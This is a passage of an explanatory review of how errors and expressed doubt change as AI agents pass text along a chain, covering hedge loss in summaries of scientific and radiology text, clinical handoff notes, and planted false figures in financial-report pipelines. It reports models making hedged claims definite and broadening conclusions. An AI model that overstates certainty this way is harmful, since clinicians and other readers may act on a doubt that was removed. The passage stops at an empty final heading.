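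It also fits better when a mistake has irreversible effects, such as a payment to a criminal. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented rates. At each step, an error-free run has a 3 per cent chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5 per cent chance of failing irreversibly. If no errors are corrected, about 10 per cent of runs survive 100 steps. If each step corrects a quarter of the runs with errors, about 60 per cent survive. Survival still falls as the chain gets longer, because some errors cause irreversible failure before they are corrected.

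Reliability can also fall faster than exponentially if one error makes the next more likely. When Sinha and colleagues put mistakes into a model's record of its earlier answers, its later answers got worse, although models that reasoned before answering were not affected. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model working as an agent completed 76 per cent of short tasks. At the same reliability per step, it would have completed 33 per cent of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22 per cent. The longer tasks may have been harder at each step, so this doesn't prove that errors caused more errors.

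It is hard to tell from success rates alone which pattern an agent follows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents might have a constant chance of failing per minute of that length, so that their success rate would decay exponentially as tasks get longer. He withdrew the suggestion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis of METR's data indicated that the risk falls as a task continues. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that data of this kind cannot establish that the risk falls within a task either, because they mix easy and hard tasks. If half of all tasks carry a constant 1 per cent risk of failure per step and the other half a constant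 20 per cent, the average risk still falls from 10.5 per cent at the first step to 3 per cent at the eleventh, because most of the hard tasks have failed by then.

### What a later step cannot recover

The data processing inequality is a theorem about information passed along a chain. If someone writes a report using only a summary of a source, the report cannot contain more information about the source than the summary did. In symbols, *I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*), where *X* is the source, *Y* is the summary, *Z* is the report, and *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

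Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply this to messages between AI agents. They prove that having the fuller text never makes the best achievable error rate worse, because anyone who has it could write the shorter text from it and then decide exactly as a reader of the shorter text would.

Much can be lost when one step passes on only its conclusion. Suppose 90 of 100 invoices have a delivery note, and that 95 per cent of those with a note are genuine, compared with 20 per cent of those without. The first step reads the files and reports only that all 100 "appear payable". The best the next step can do is pay them all, which means 12.5 wrong payments on average. If the message had shown which invoices had delivery notes, the next step could have paid those 90 and held the other 10, reducing the average to 6.5 mistakes: 4.5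 wrong payments and 2 wrongly withheld ones. A more capable model at the second step would do no better with the original message, because nothing in it distinguishes one invoice from another.

Passing on a probability instead of a bare conclusion doesn't always solve the problem. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) describe an order for a connector that comes in two equally common types. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each correctly reports a 50 per cent chance that they match, and combining the two reports still gives 50 per cent. If the agents had passed on the types instead, anyone could have seen whether they matched. In a more complicated version with 60 cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

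Summaries can still help, because the theorem concerns the best possible reader and real models often make poor use of long texts. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had a model reconcile ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. At every length, a series of agents that each handled five transactions and then passed on a note did better than one agent that kept all the transactions in context. The notes lost some information, but the single agent lost more by working with so much text.

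The inequality doesn't apply to a step that opens the original files, because that step no longer depends only on the previous step's text. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) separate two ways of improving a decision. More calculation can make better use of the reports already received, but only new information from the source can lower the smallest achievable error. In the invoice example, checking the message again leaves 12.5 expected mistakes, while looking up the delivery notes reduces them to 6.5. The CIA's interview with Curveball in 2004 also gave the agency fresh access to the source, which further study of the translated reports alone could not have provided.

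Such access can take little communication if the later step can identify what it needs. In another of Chu and Shen's experiments, one agent had an error code, another had the manual, and messages between them had a tight length limit. The agents reached the right answer in 74 of 100 cases when the second sent as much of the manual as would fit, and in all 100 when the first began by asking for the relevant entry.

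The knowledge an AI model acquired in training is another source of information. Bara points out that a model told only to paraphrase a report may use this knowledge to correct the report or add to it. It might fix a port name that an earlier step got wrong, or replace a correct but unusual name with a more familiar one, and a reader of the new text couldn't tell which had happened.

Access to the source also affects the error rate at which a chain settles. With new errors still at 5 per cent, a chain whose steps can check the source, and so correct 60 per cent of errors, would settle at about 8 per cent. If the steps see only the previous text and correct 5 per cent of errors, half of all outputs will eventually be wrong.

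## What happens to expressed doubt when AI rewrites a text

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may", "possibly" or "suggests", that marks a claim as uncertain. Hedges are easy to lose because a sentence still makes sense without them, as when "The shadow may be a tumour" becomes "The shadow is a tumour". Human editors deleted hedges from the Iraq estimate's key judgments. AI models now do a lot of summarising and rewriting, and two studies from June 2026 measured how often the resulting text still expresses the original doubt.

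### From "could be" to "are"

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) define certainty distortion as a change in how certain a text sounds after a rewrite that should have preserved its meaning. They measure it as the share of rewrites that sound either more or less certain than the source.

The researchers showed an AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, each original and its rewrite without saying which was which, and asked which expressed its main finding more confidently. The model answered on a five-point scale, then rated the pair again in the opposite order, because models can favour a text for its position. If the two answers favoured different texts, the researchers counted the pair as a tie. They also had 129 people judge a sample of 240 pairs. People often disagreed with each other, but the model agreed with the average human judgment better than a typical person did (a rank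 correlation of 0.47, against 0.34). The model's ratings are therefore reasonable for averages over hundreds of sentences, but weak evidence about any one sentence.

Five models, most of them small, paraphrased 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences in the style of the New York Times and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients. Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38 to 64 per cent of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and news style changed 44 to 75 per cent. For the X-ray sentences, paraphrasing changed 24 to 38 per cent and plain language changed 13 to 27 per cent. Most of the changes were slight. If only "clearly" different pairs count, the range for news style falls to between 4 and 16 per cent.

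Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both medical and scientific sentences. GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it in the medical sentences, but did both about equally often in the scientific ones. Llama 3.3 70B was also balanced on the scientific sentences, but lowered certainty more often than it raised it in the medical ones. When the models worked on whole academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of a smaller share of the claims, 15 to 25 per cent, but raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers have not checked the measurements for whole abstracts against human judgments.

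Belem and colleagues then had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output, for five paraphrases in total. In the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase. In the X-ray sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original kept rising, while the share that sounded less certain hardly changed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share that sounded more certain rose from 20 per cent after one paraphrase to 40 per cent after five. In one sentence, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The first change is so slight that a checker comparing neighbouring versions would probably accept it.

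In the two models whose sentences the researchers tracked individually, a sentence that had become more certain than its source rarely changed back. This makes sense because nothing in the input "effusions are present" indicates that the radiologist wrote "could be".

It is less clear why the medical sentences kept changing when the scientific ones stopped. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges, 4.84 per 100 words against 1.54, so more may have been left to weaken after the first paraphrase. This is plausible, but the two kinds of text differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not separate their effects. The researchers had picked half of the X-ray sentences for their uncertain wording, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary reports.

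### Doubt in a clinical handoff note

When a patient moves from one clinician to another, the first often writes a short summary for the second. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether AI models preserve a diagnosis's uncertainty when they write these summaries. They used software to find 9,184 phrases expressing how sure the writer is about a diagnosis in 1,200 documents, which were hospital discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports.

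One sentence, from a scan with badly timed contrast dye, reads "no large central filling defect is seen, but pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded". A pulmonary embolism is a clot in a lung artery. The researchers call the phrase that expresses the doubt, "cannot be excluded", a cue. A doctor who reads the whole sentence might order another scan. A doctor who reads that the patient has an embolism might start treatment, and a doctor who reads only the first half might do neither.

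The study sorts cues into five levels: certainly absent ("no evidence of"), probably present ("likely"), possibly present ("cannot be excluded"), indeterminate ("unclear"), and not asserted, for a condition someone still has to check ("rule out"). Three models wrote handoff notes, first with an instruction to be concise and accurate, then with a longer one that also told them not to make hedged statements definite.

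| Model | Instruction | Diagnosis mentioned | Same level | Stated as definite | Somewhat firmer | More hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | 55% | 43% | 42% | 5% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | With warning | 68% | 63% | 25% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 50% | 46% | 38% | 5% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With warning | 62% | 63% | 24% | 4% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Plain | 53% | 44% | 38% | 6% | 2% |
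| gpt-oss-120b | With warning | 59% | 56% | 29% | 5% | 2% |

The last four columns are shares of the diagnoses that the note mentioned, and 7 to 10 per cent of those diagnoses fit none of the four. Multiplying the third and fourth columns suggests that, with the plain instruction, only about a quarter of the original statements reached the next doctor with their level of certainty unchanged. Many of the omissions may have been sensible, since a summary has to leave things out. The models did worse when they rewrote the documents for patients, keeping the right level of certainty for only 34 to 39 per cent of the diagnoses they mentioned.

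The "stated as definite" figures probably exaggerate how often a hedge disappeared. About 35 per cent of the cues are plain negatives such as "no evidence of", which express no doubt. If a model dropped one of those, the next doctor would read that the patient has a disease the first doctor had ruled out, and it is hard to believe that models did this in two cases out of five. The software also makes mistakes. Human reviewers found that it had extracted the phrases correctly in 82 per cent of a sample. Du and colleagues do not explain how they identified the level of certainty in the notes. If they used the same lists of phrases, a note with an unlisted hedge such as "perhaps" would have counted as definite. But the warning cut the "definite" share by 9 to 17 percentage points, and at least that much of the share was probably real, because measurement errors should affect both instructions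 about equally.

### Human summarisers, and models that add doubt

People also drop qualifications when they summarize, so the rate at which AI does so is more informative when compared with the human rate. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries from ten models for conclusions broader than the source's. A summary might turn a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general, or into a recommendation. For 100 medical articles, they also checked summaries written by experts for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles themselves.

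The study measured the scope of claims rather than hedges, and the researchers tested the newest of the ten models in March 2025. Claims in the three Claude models' summaries were not significantly broader than those in the original abstracts.

Belem and colleagues also compared the models with journalists who had written about the same scientific findings. By the same measure, 24 per cent of the journalists' sentences differed in certainty from the originals, compared with 44 to 75 per cent of the models'. The comparison is rough, because the journalists may have had more context and different aims, but it suggests that the models were doing more than reproducing the average journalist's habits.

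Some models err by making claims less certain. When the full-sized GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific sentences in news style, it made 15 per cent more certain and 31 per cent less certain. With the X-ray sentences, the same model changed the certainty of 19 per cent and made 16 per cent more certain. It would therefore be a mistake to correct for a model's bias by assuming that it always overstates. Unneeded hedges also do harm, since a reader may ignore a well-supported warning if it sounds tentative.

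There is also evidence that some summaries change little. *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries* found that ChatGPT's plain-language versions of *Cochrane* reviews of the medical evidence on cancer treatments were as conclusive as the original abstracts. But the study rated the conclusiveness of each summary as a whole by placing it in a category, and a summary could lose several hedges without changing category.

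A summary can also remove both doubt and certainty. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, used a small, older model to summarise Japanese medical videos, and found that tentative and confident words both became rarer, as did informal hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of". A second model then judged whether each video was reliable. It mistook 1 of 64 misleading videos for a reliable one when given full transcripts, and 32 when given summaries. Added certainty alone can't explain this. The summaries had also lost much of the emotional and conversational language that might have shown that the videos were misleading.

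### Which explanations researchers have tested

The simplest explanation is that a model shortening a text may cut a hedge before it cuts the claim. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But among news-style rewrites within one word of the original length, several models still made 45 to 55 per cent sound more certain, so shortening is probably one of several causes.

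Randomness in word choice does not explain the shifts either. A model normally picks each word with some randomness from among the likely ones, but with greedy decoding it always picks the most likely. Greedy decoding made distortion 9 to 20 per cent more common, mostly by adding certainty, so these models' most likely wording often seems to be the more confident one. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite when they set randomness to its minimum, which cut the odds of an overbroad conclusion by 76 per cent. They used older models and measured a different fault, so both findings may be right, but reducing randomness is not a dependable remedy.

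Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they already treat as true. They asked the models about each scientific claim separately and found almost no relation between the answers and the changes in certainty. Failure to notice hedges does not fully explain the changes either. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one cue at a time and asked what level of certainty it expressed, the model was right 78 per cent of the time. It was weakest on "possible", which it confused with neighbouring levels, but it recognised doubt considerably more often than it preserved it.

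Models may have learned to leave out hedges by training on science journalism, which tends to omit them, but this is still conjecture. When writing in news style, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured phrases like "Researchers have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' "We find" and distorted less. That pattern fits the explanation, but a direct test would compare models trained on different texts. This explanation also can't account for the distortion in ordinary paraphrases.

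Training for helpfulness may be another cause. Developers commonly train chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly, and if raters prefer confident answers, the model learns to sound confident. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons that models are overconfident. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues found that a preference for confident wording emerged after such training, and that human raters penalised expressions of uncertainty. However, that research was about answering questions, which is a different task from preserving somebody else's hedge.

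Training may have mixed effects on calibration. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that training models to follow instructions worsened the calibration of their internal probabilities but improved the calibration of their stated confidence.

Instructions to the model help somewhat. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together, the three instructions reduced distortion from 51 to 40 per cent in scientific paraphrases and from 64 to 42 per cent in news-style ones. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. This removes the average bias, but a doctor or commander who reads an overstated sentence can still be misled by it, even if another sentence elsewhere is understated.

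A general request for accuracy can make broad conclusions more common in AI summaries. Of 100 medical abstracts in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, 20 contained a broad conclusion. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries when the prompt only asked for a summary, and 80 when it also asked the model to avoid inaccuracies.

### Whether a model's hedges reflect its own confidence

When a model makes a judgment itself, as the chatbot did about the Chinese ship's cargo, its wording should reflect how confident it is. Researchers often estimate this internal confidence by asking the model the same question many times. If nine of ten further answers are consistent with the first, the estimate is about 90 per cent, though the model can still be consistently wrong.

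In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if differently from people. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when its internal confidence was 80 per cent, readers could learn what the word meant. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. The averages for different hedges were close together and shifted from one set of questions to another. Predictions of a model's confidence from its hedges were typically off by 8 to 16 percentage points on similar questions, and by 12 to 29 points on a different set.

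Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. When the researchers excluded those sentences, the average rank correlation between sets of questions fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. For such models, a reader can learn something from the presence of a hedge but much less from its wording.

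A model's stated confidence can also be too low. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models in seven languages on multiple-choice questions. The models' internal probabilities for each option matched their accuracy better than the confidence they expressed in words or percentages. Some models reported confidence below 25 per cent on four-option questions, where a random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time.

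Readers also interpret the same hedge differently. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent. Even if a hedge survives every rewrite, the last reader may therefore understand it differently than its author intended. This is a reason to give such words fixed ranges, as Directive 203 does.

Training can bring a model's words closer to its internal confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model gives a confidence score for each sentence it writes and is rewarded when the scores match its consistency across repeated answers. Good answers earn extra weight if the model accurately predicted how well its scores would match. A second model then replaces the scores with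 suitable hedges.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between stated and internal confidence, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 reached 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them. Replacing the numeric confidence scores with words barely changed the results, with Llama falling to 0.82 and Qwen staying at 0.83. The rewriting model was given a score for each sentence and a list of hedges matched to the scores, so it did not have to infer the degree of doubt from the prose. A chain of reports could likewise carry a confidence score beside each claim.

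Liu and colleagues trained small models and tested them on answering questions. A model that summarises a radiologist's report has to express the radiologist's doubt, even if its own confidence is high, and this training does not reward that.

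## How a false statement passes from one AI agent to the next

A summariser that drops a hedge makes a tentative claim too firm. If the claim was already false, the harm depends on whether later steps repeat it, correct it or leave it out. Four studies from 2026 examined what happens to such errors when several AI models read each other's work. In these studies, an agent is any model with its own role, even if it only writes text.

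### From a false cost to an approved report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. The Researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings, the Analyst calculates growth rates and ratios from them, the Writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the Reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each later agent sees only the text the previous one wrote. After the Researcher's step, Singh and Pawar used software to change 346 figures across 140 questions, moving amounts of money up or down by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

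The paper's example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, which is roughly what the company spent on making its products. The true figure was $63.1 billion, but the Researcher's text gives $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates from this that costs rose 8.3 per cent. The Writer reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer, which has no filings to consult, approves the report as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

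Each step made the error harder to check. Anyone with the filing can compare the $71.2 billion with a single line. Checking the growth rate takes the right costs for two years, and no single figure in the filing can confirm or refute the explanation about supply chains. (The Boeing figure is only 12.8 per cent too high, which is outside the stated range for planted errors, so it may be an illustration rather than one of the 346.)

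Singh and Pawar tried two ways of detecting the false figures at every step. GPT-4o flagged suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values, including the Researcher's text from before the change.

| Text checked | AI judge | Comparison program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
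| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came when the Analyst and the Writer transformed the figures. The Reviewer changed little, so its text was about as hard to check as the Writer's.

A judge without sources can only assess whether a figure looks plausible. Among other models given the Researcher's text, detection ranged from 51.4 per cent for Llama 3 70B to 87.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen3.5-397B caught 98 per cent of the false percentages but only 86 per cent of the false dollar amounts, probably because a large company's costs would still look plausible if overstated by 20 per cent. The study did not test errors below 5 per cent, which would presumably be even harder to notice.

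By the end of the chain, 82 of the 346 false figures (23.7 per cent) escaped both detection methods, and Singh and Pawar conclude that the chain had made them invisible. But some or all of the 82 may have been missing from the final report. A Writer with a 500-word limit has to leave figures out, and the detection rates appear to count a missing figure as one that escaped. In a later experiment with a different model, when nobody checked the text, 96.8 per cent of the false figures were still there after the Researcher, 92.2 per cent after the Analyst, 65.9 per cent after the Writer and 60.7 per cent after the Reviewer.

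Counting planted figures can also understate the damage. If the Writer drops the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3 per cent, the report is still wrong even though it no longer contains the planted figure.

### Checks at the end and at every hand-off

The later experiment compared three versions of the chain, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no check, one had a check after the Reviewer, and one had a gate at every hand-off.

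| | No check | Final check | Check at every hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". Their experiment can't show this, because the final check ran after the report was finished, so it could flag false figures but not correct them. The gates, by contrast, passed corrections to the next agent. The final check couldn't change the number of false figures in the reports, so the 2.3-point difference between it and no check must be due to chance.

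A fairer test would let the final check send the report back to the Writer. The check would have found many errors to send back, since the comparison program in the first experiment still flagged 67.1 per cent of the false figures in the Reviewer's text. Gates might well perform better in this test too, because figures are easier to match before the Analyst and the Writer have transformed them, but the size of any advantage is unknown.

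Random variation may account for a good part of the 0.51-point drop in quality scores, from 4.44 to 3.93, that the researchers attribute to the gates. An AI evaluator gave these scores for how consistent each report was with itself. Reports with a final check should be no better than reports with no check, but they scored 0.28 points higher. The gates did do some harm, because in 87 of the 266 cases where a gate intervened, the next agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one, which left a gap in the report.

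The gates were also given the correct values. Each was a program that compared numbers with these values and accepted differences of up to 2 per cent. The gates wrongly rejected a correct figure only once in 266 interventions. In ordinary use, a gate would first have to find the right line in the right filing, and would probably make more mistakes.

The paper's mathematical model is less convincing than its measurements. The three gates missed 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent of the false figures. Multiplying these rates predicts that 10.6 per cent would get past all three, but 23.1 per cent did. The multiplication assumes that the gates miss figures independently, and they clearly didn't, since about 94 per cent of the figures that got past the first gate also got past the other two. One would expect this of three copies of the same program, because if the first can't match "71200" with "$71.2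 billion", the others can't either.

Singh and Pawar compare the predicted 10.6 per cent with the 16.2 per cent of false figures left in the final reports, rather than the 23.1 per cent that the gates missed, which makes the model look more accurate. The share in the final reports is presumably lower because the Writer dropped some of the false figures that got past the gates.

Prose seems to make false figures harder to catch, but much less than the 89.3 per cent suggests. Singh and Pawar take that result as evidence that an error is almost impossible to remove once it is part of a narrative. But the earlier gates had already led agents to remove most of the planted figures, so only 24.6 per cent were still in the text at the third gate. That gate flagged 10.7 per cent of the original total. If it flagged only figures that were still there, it caught about 43 per cent of them. By the same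 calculation, the first gate caught 78 per cent and the second 74 per cent.

### Agents that can see the original question

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Hallucination Cascade* that false claims became rarer as a text passed from agent to agent, almost the opposite result. In their main experiment, they planted no errors and had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B write in turn on ten topics, such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new version. Half of the 500 chains had two agents and half had three.

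The researchers split each answer into separate claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), using both its similarity to a list of reference facts and an AI judge's opinion. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. Factual accuracy, which they measured separately, fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

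They also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The next agent corrected 35 per cent of them, weakened 19 per cent, kept 21 per cent as they were and made 7 per cent worse. Another 15 per cent disappeared or were overcorrected, meaning that an agent distorted or removed something true. Some of the improvement therefore came from saying less, which the scoring rewards because a true claim that isn't on the reference list can still count as unsupported. A single model with access to retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score than the three-agent chain (0.352) but was more accurate (0.815).

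A bigger problem with comparing chains of different lengths is that, in the main experiment, GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. Llama's reported average, 0.272413, is identical to the average for the last agent in three-agent chains, and GPT-5.3's is identical to the average for first agents. The lower score at the third step could therefore be due to the extra step or to Llama.

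The researchers also tried all six orders of the three models, which helps to separate the two effects. Chains ending with Llama had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first, so seeing two earlier answers seems to have improved its score by about 0.09. That gain is worthwhile but smaller than the 0.15 in the main experiment. GPT-5.3's accuracy was about 0.79 in either position, which suggests that the loss of accuracy in the main experiment had more to do with Llama than with the length of the chain.

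### Predicting how far an error will spread

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present REPA, a model meant to predict an error's effect on a whole system from measurements of each agent. To fit the model, they run every question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. An AI judge then rates how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs in factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task.

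For each agent, REPA estimates two tables of numbers, or matrices. *A* converts changes in the material that reaches the agent, including other agents' messages, into changes in its input. *M* converts changes in its input into changes in its output:

*input change* = *A* × *incoming changes*

*output change* = *M* × *input change*

REPA predicts the change in the final answer by multiplying these matrices along every route from the planted error to the last agent and adding up the results. With one kind of error and a single line of agents, this is ordinary multiplication. If three agents each halve the change they receive, an eighth of the original change reaches the end. An agent that doubles the change would cancel the effect of one that halves it.

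The researchers tested REPA on three Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters, and six ways of organising the agents, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate. The questions required facts from several Wikipedia articles. REPA was good at predicting which arrangements would spread errors most. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best simpler method. REPA was much less good at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the same simpler method.

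The measurements may also make the pattern look clearer than it is, because the AI judge used for these predictions could see which error the researchers had meant to plant, although it was instructed not to treat this as evidence.

Yu and colleagues' most useful result for understanding chains, which doesn't depend on REPA's predictions, is that a planted error lowers accuracy far more when all the agents share it than when only one receives it. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in shared material, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it was in one agent's input. In the second case the other agents still had the right information and could contradict or outvote the one that was wrong. When all the agents have the same false information, their agreement is worthless as confirmation, like that of several intelligence services that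 all relied on Curveball. When there were no planted errors, the largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the agents shared an error.

This helps explain why the planted figures survived so well in Singh and Pawar's chain. The chain has only one route, so every agent after the Researcher depends on the same false number, and none has a separate copy of the correct one.

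### Passing on, correcting and overriding

An agent that receives an error can pass it on or correct it, and an agent that receives a correct answer can turn it into a wrong one. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these three cases. The closest earlier method assumes that doubt about a message can only increase doubt about the reply, so it cannot easily represent an agent that rightly rejects what it reads.

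Their method, IE-Prop, estimates the chance that each agent's answer is wrong after the system has finished. It begins with a measure of the agent's own uncertainty, such as its stated confidence, and converts this to log-odds, *b* (the natural logarithm of the odds that the answer is wrong). A small trained network then reads the message and the reply and produces two adjustments. One, *δ*₀, applies if the sender was right, and the other, *δ*₁, applies if the sender was wrong. Since the method doesn't know which is the case, it weights them by the estimated chance *r* that the sender was wrong:

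log-odds of an error = *b* + (1 − *r*)*δ*₀ + *rδ*₁

Suppose the agent's own uncertainty suggests even odds, so that *b* is 0, and the agent copied the sender's answer. For illustration, the network might give −2 for *δ*₀ and +2 for *δ*₁, because copying lowers the agent's risk of error if the sender was right and raises it if the sender was wrong. If the sender has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the log-odds are −1.2 and the agent's risk of error is 23 per cent. If the agent had rejected the answer instead, the signs would switch and the risk would be 77 per cent. If the sender were 80 per cent likely to be wrong, these two risks would swap, with 77 per cent for copying and 23 per cent for rejecting. Each agent's risk of error becomes the value of *r* for the next agent.

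The researchers tested this on four-agent systems in three layouts: a sequence, one in which each agent reads all earlier messages, and a hierarchy in which one agent summarises the others' work. They used very small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. On mathematical and medical questions, IE-Prop beat a method that read only the final agent's text in 46 of 54 comparisons, with an average gain of about 0.05. In the sequence, carrying risk scores forward from earlier agents raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655. The improvements are modest, and the method still often ranks a right answer as riskier than a wrong one.

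IE-Prop was better at detecting overrides in one test, which used the sequence of agents answering medical questions. The researchers looked only at cases where the previous agent had been right, so any error was the receiver's own. On these cases, the AUROC was 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.88 for the largest.

The two adjustments may not mean what their names suggest, though. When the researchers gave the method labels showing which senders had been right and then swapped those labels, its predictions for the hierarchy improved. Extra training gave the adjustments their intended meaning but hardly changed how well the method predicted errors. Ganguly and colleagues therefore describe the adjustments as associations, not causes. They also don't report how often agents pass on, correct or override answers, so their results can't show whether the average step does more harm than good.

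### Whether longer chains do worse

Singh and Pawar expect more planted errors to survive in a longer chain, because each step is another chance to disguise them. But in their own counts, false figures became rarer at every step, even without checks. Jamshidi and colleagues found that chains of three agents had fewer unsupported claims than chains of two, but lost slightly more accuracy. They describe plans for chains of five and seven agents but report no results for them. Theirs is the only direct comparison of chain lengths among the four studies, since REPA and IE-Prop did not test length, but it does not separate the effect of length from that of the choice of model.

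The studies probably disagree mainly because their agents had different information. An agent that sees the question about photosynthesis can use what it learned in training to correct an earlier answer, but one that receives a false cost for Boeing without the company's filing usually can't recover the true figure, as the data processing inequality would suggest.

Bu, Peng and colleagues tested this explanation directly in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026). They split each of 120 arithmetic problems into four steps and planted a wrong intermediate result in the first. The error clearly reduced accuracy in three of the four small models. Chains of agents using those three models kept 23 to 37 per cent of their normal accuracy when later agents saw only the previous message, and 69 to 71 per cent when all three later agents could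 also see the original problem. Most of the gain came from showing the problem to the first agent after the error.

Agents that received every earlier message still did better after an error when they could also see the original problem. Once all the later agents could see it, the extra messages made no detectable difference in these three models. The earliest message contained the error, so a fuller history also repeated it. To check whether the extra length of the text explained the benefit, the researchers replaced the words of the problem with blanks, and nearly all the benefit disappeared.

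More steps can reduce accuracy even if nobody plants an error. In three of the four models Bu and colleagues tested, the four-step chain did worse than one direct request, scoring 57 per cent against 83 in one case. A three-step version of the same task did about as well as the direct request, but it also divided the work differently, so this is weak evidence about the effect of length itself. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) similarly puts the error rate of multi-agent systems at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

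### Tests on current frontier models

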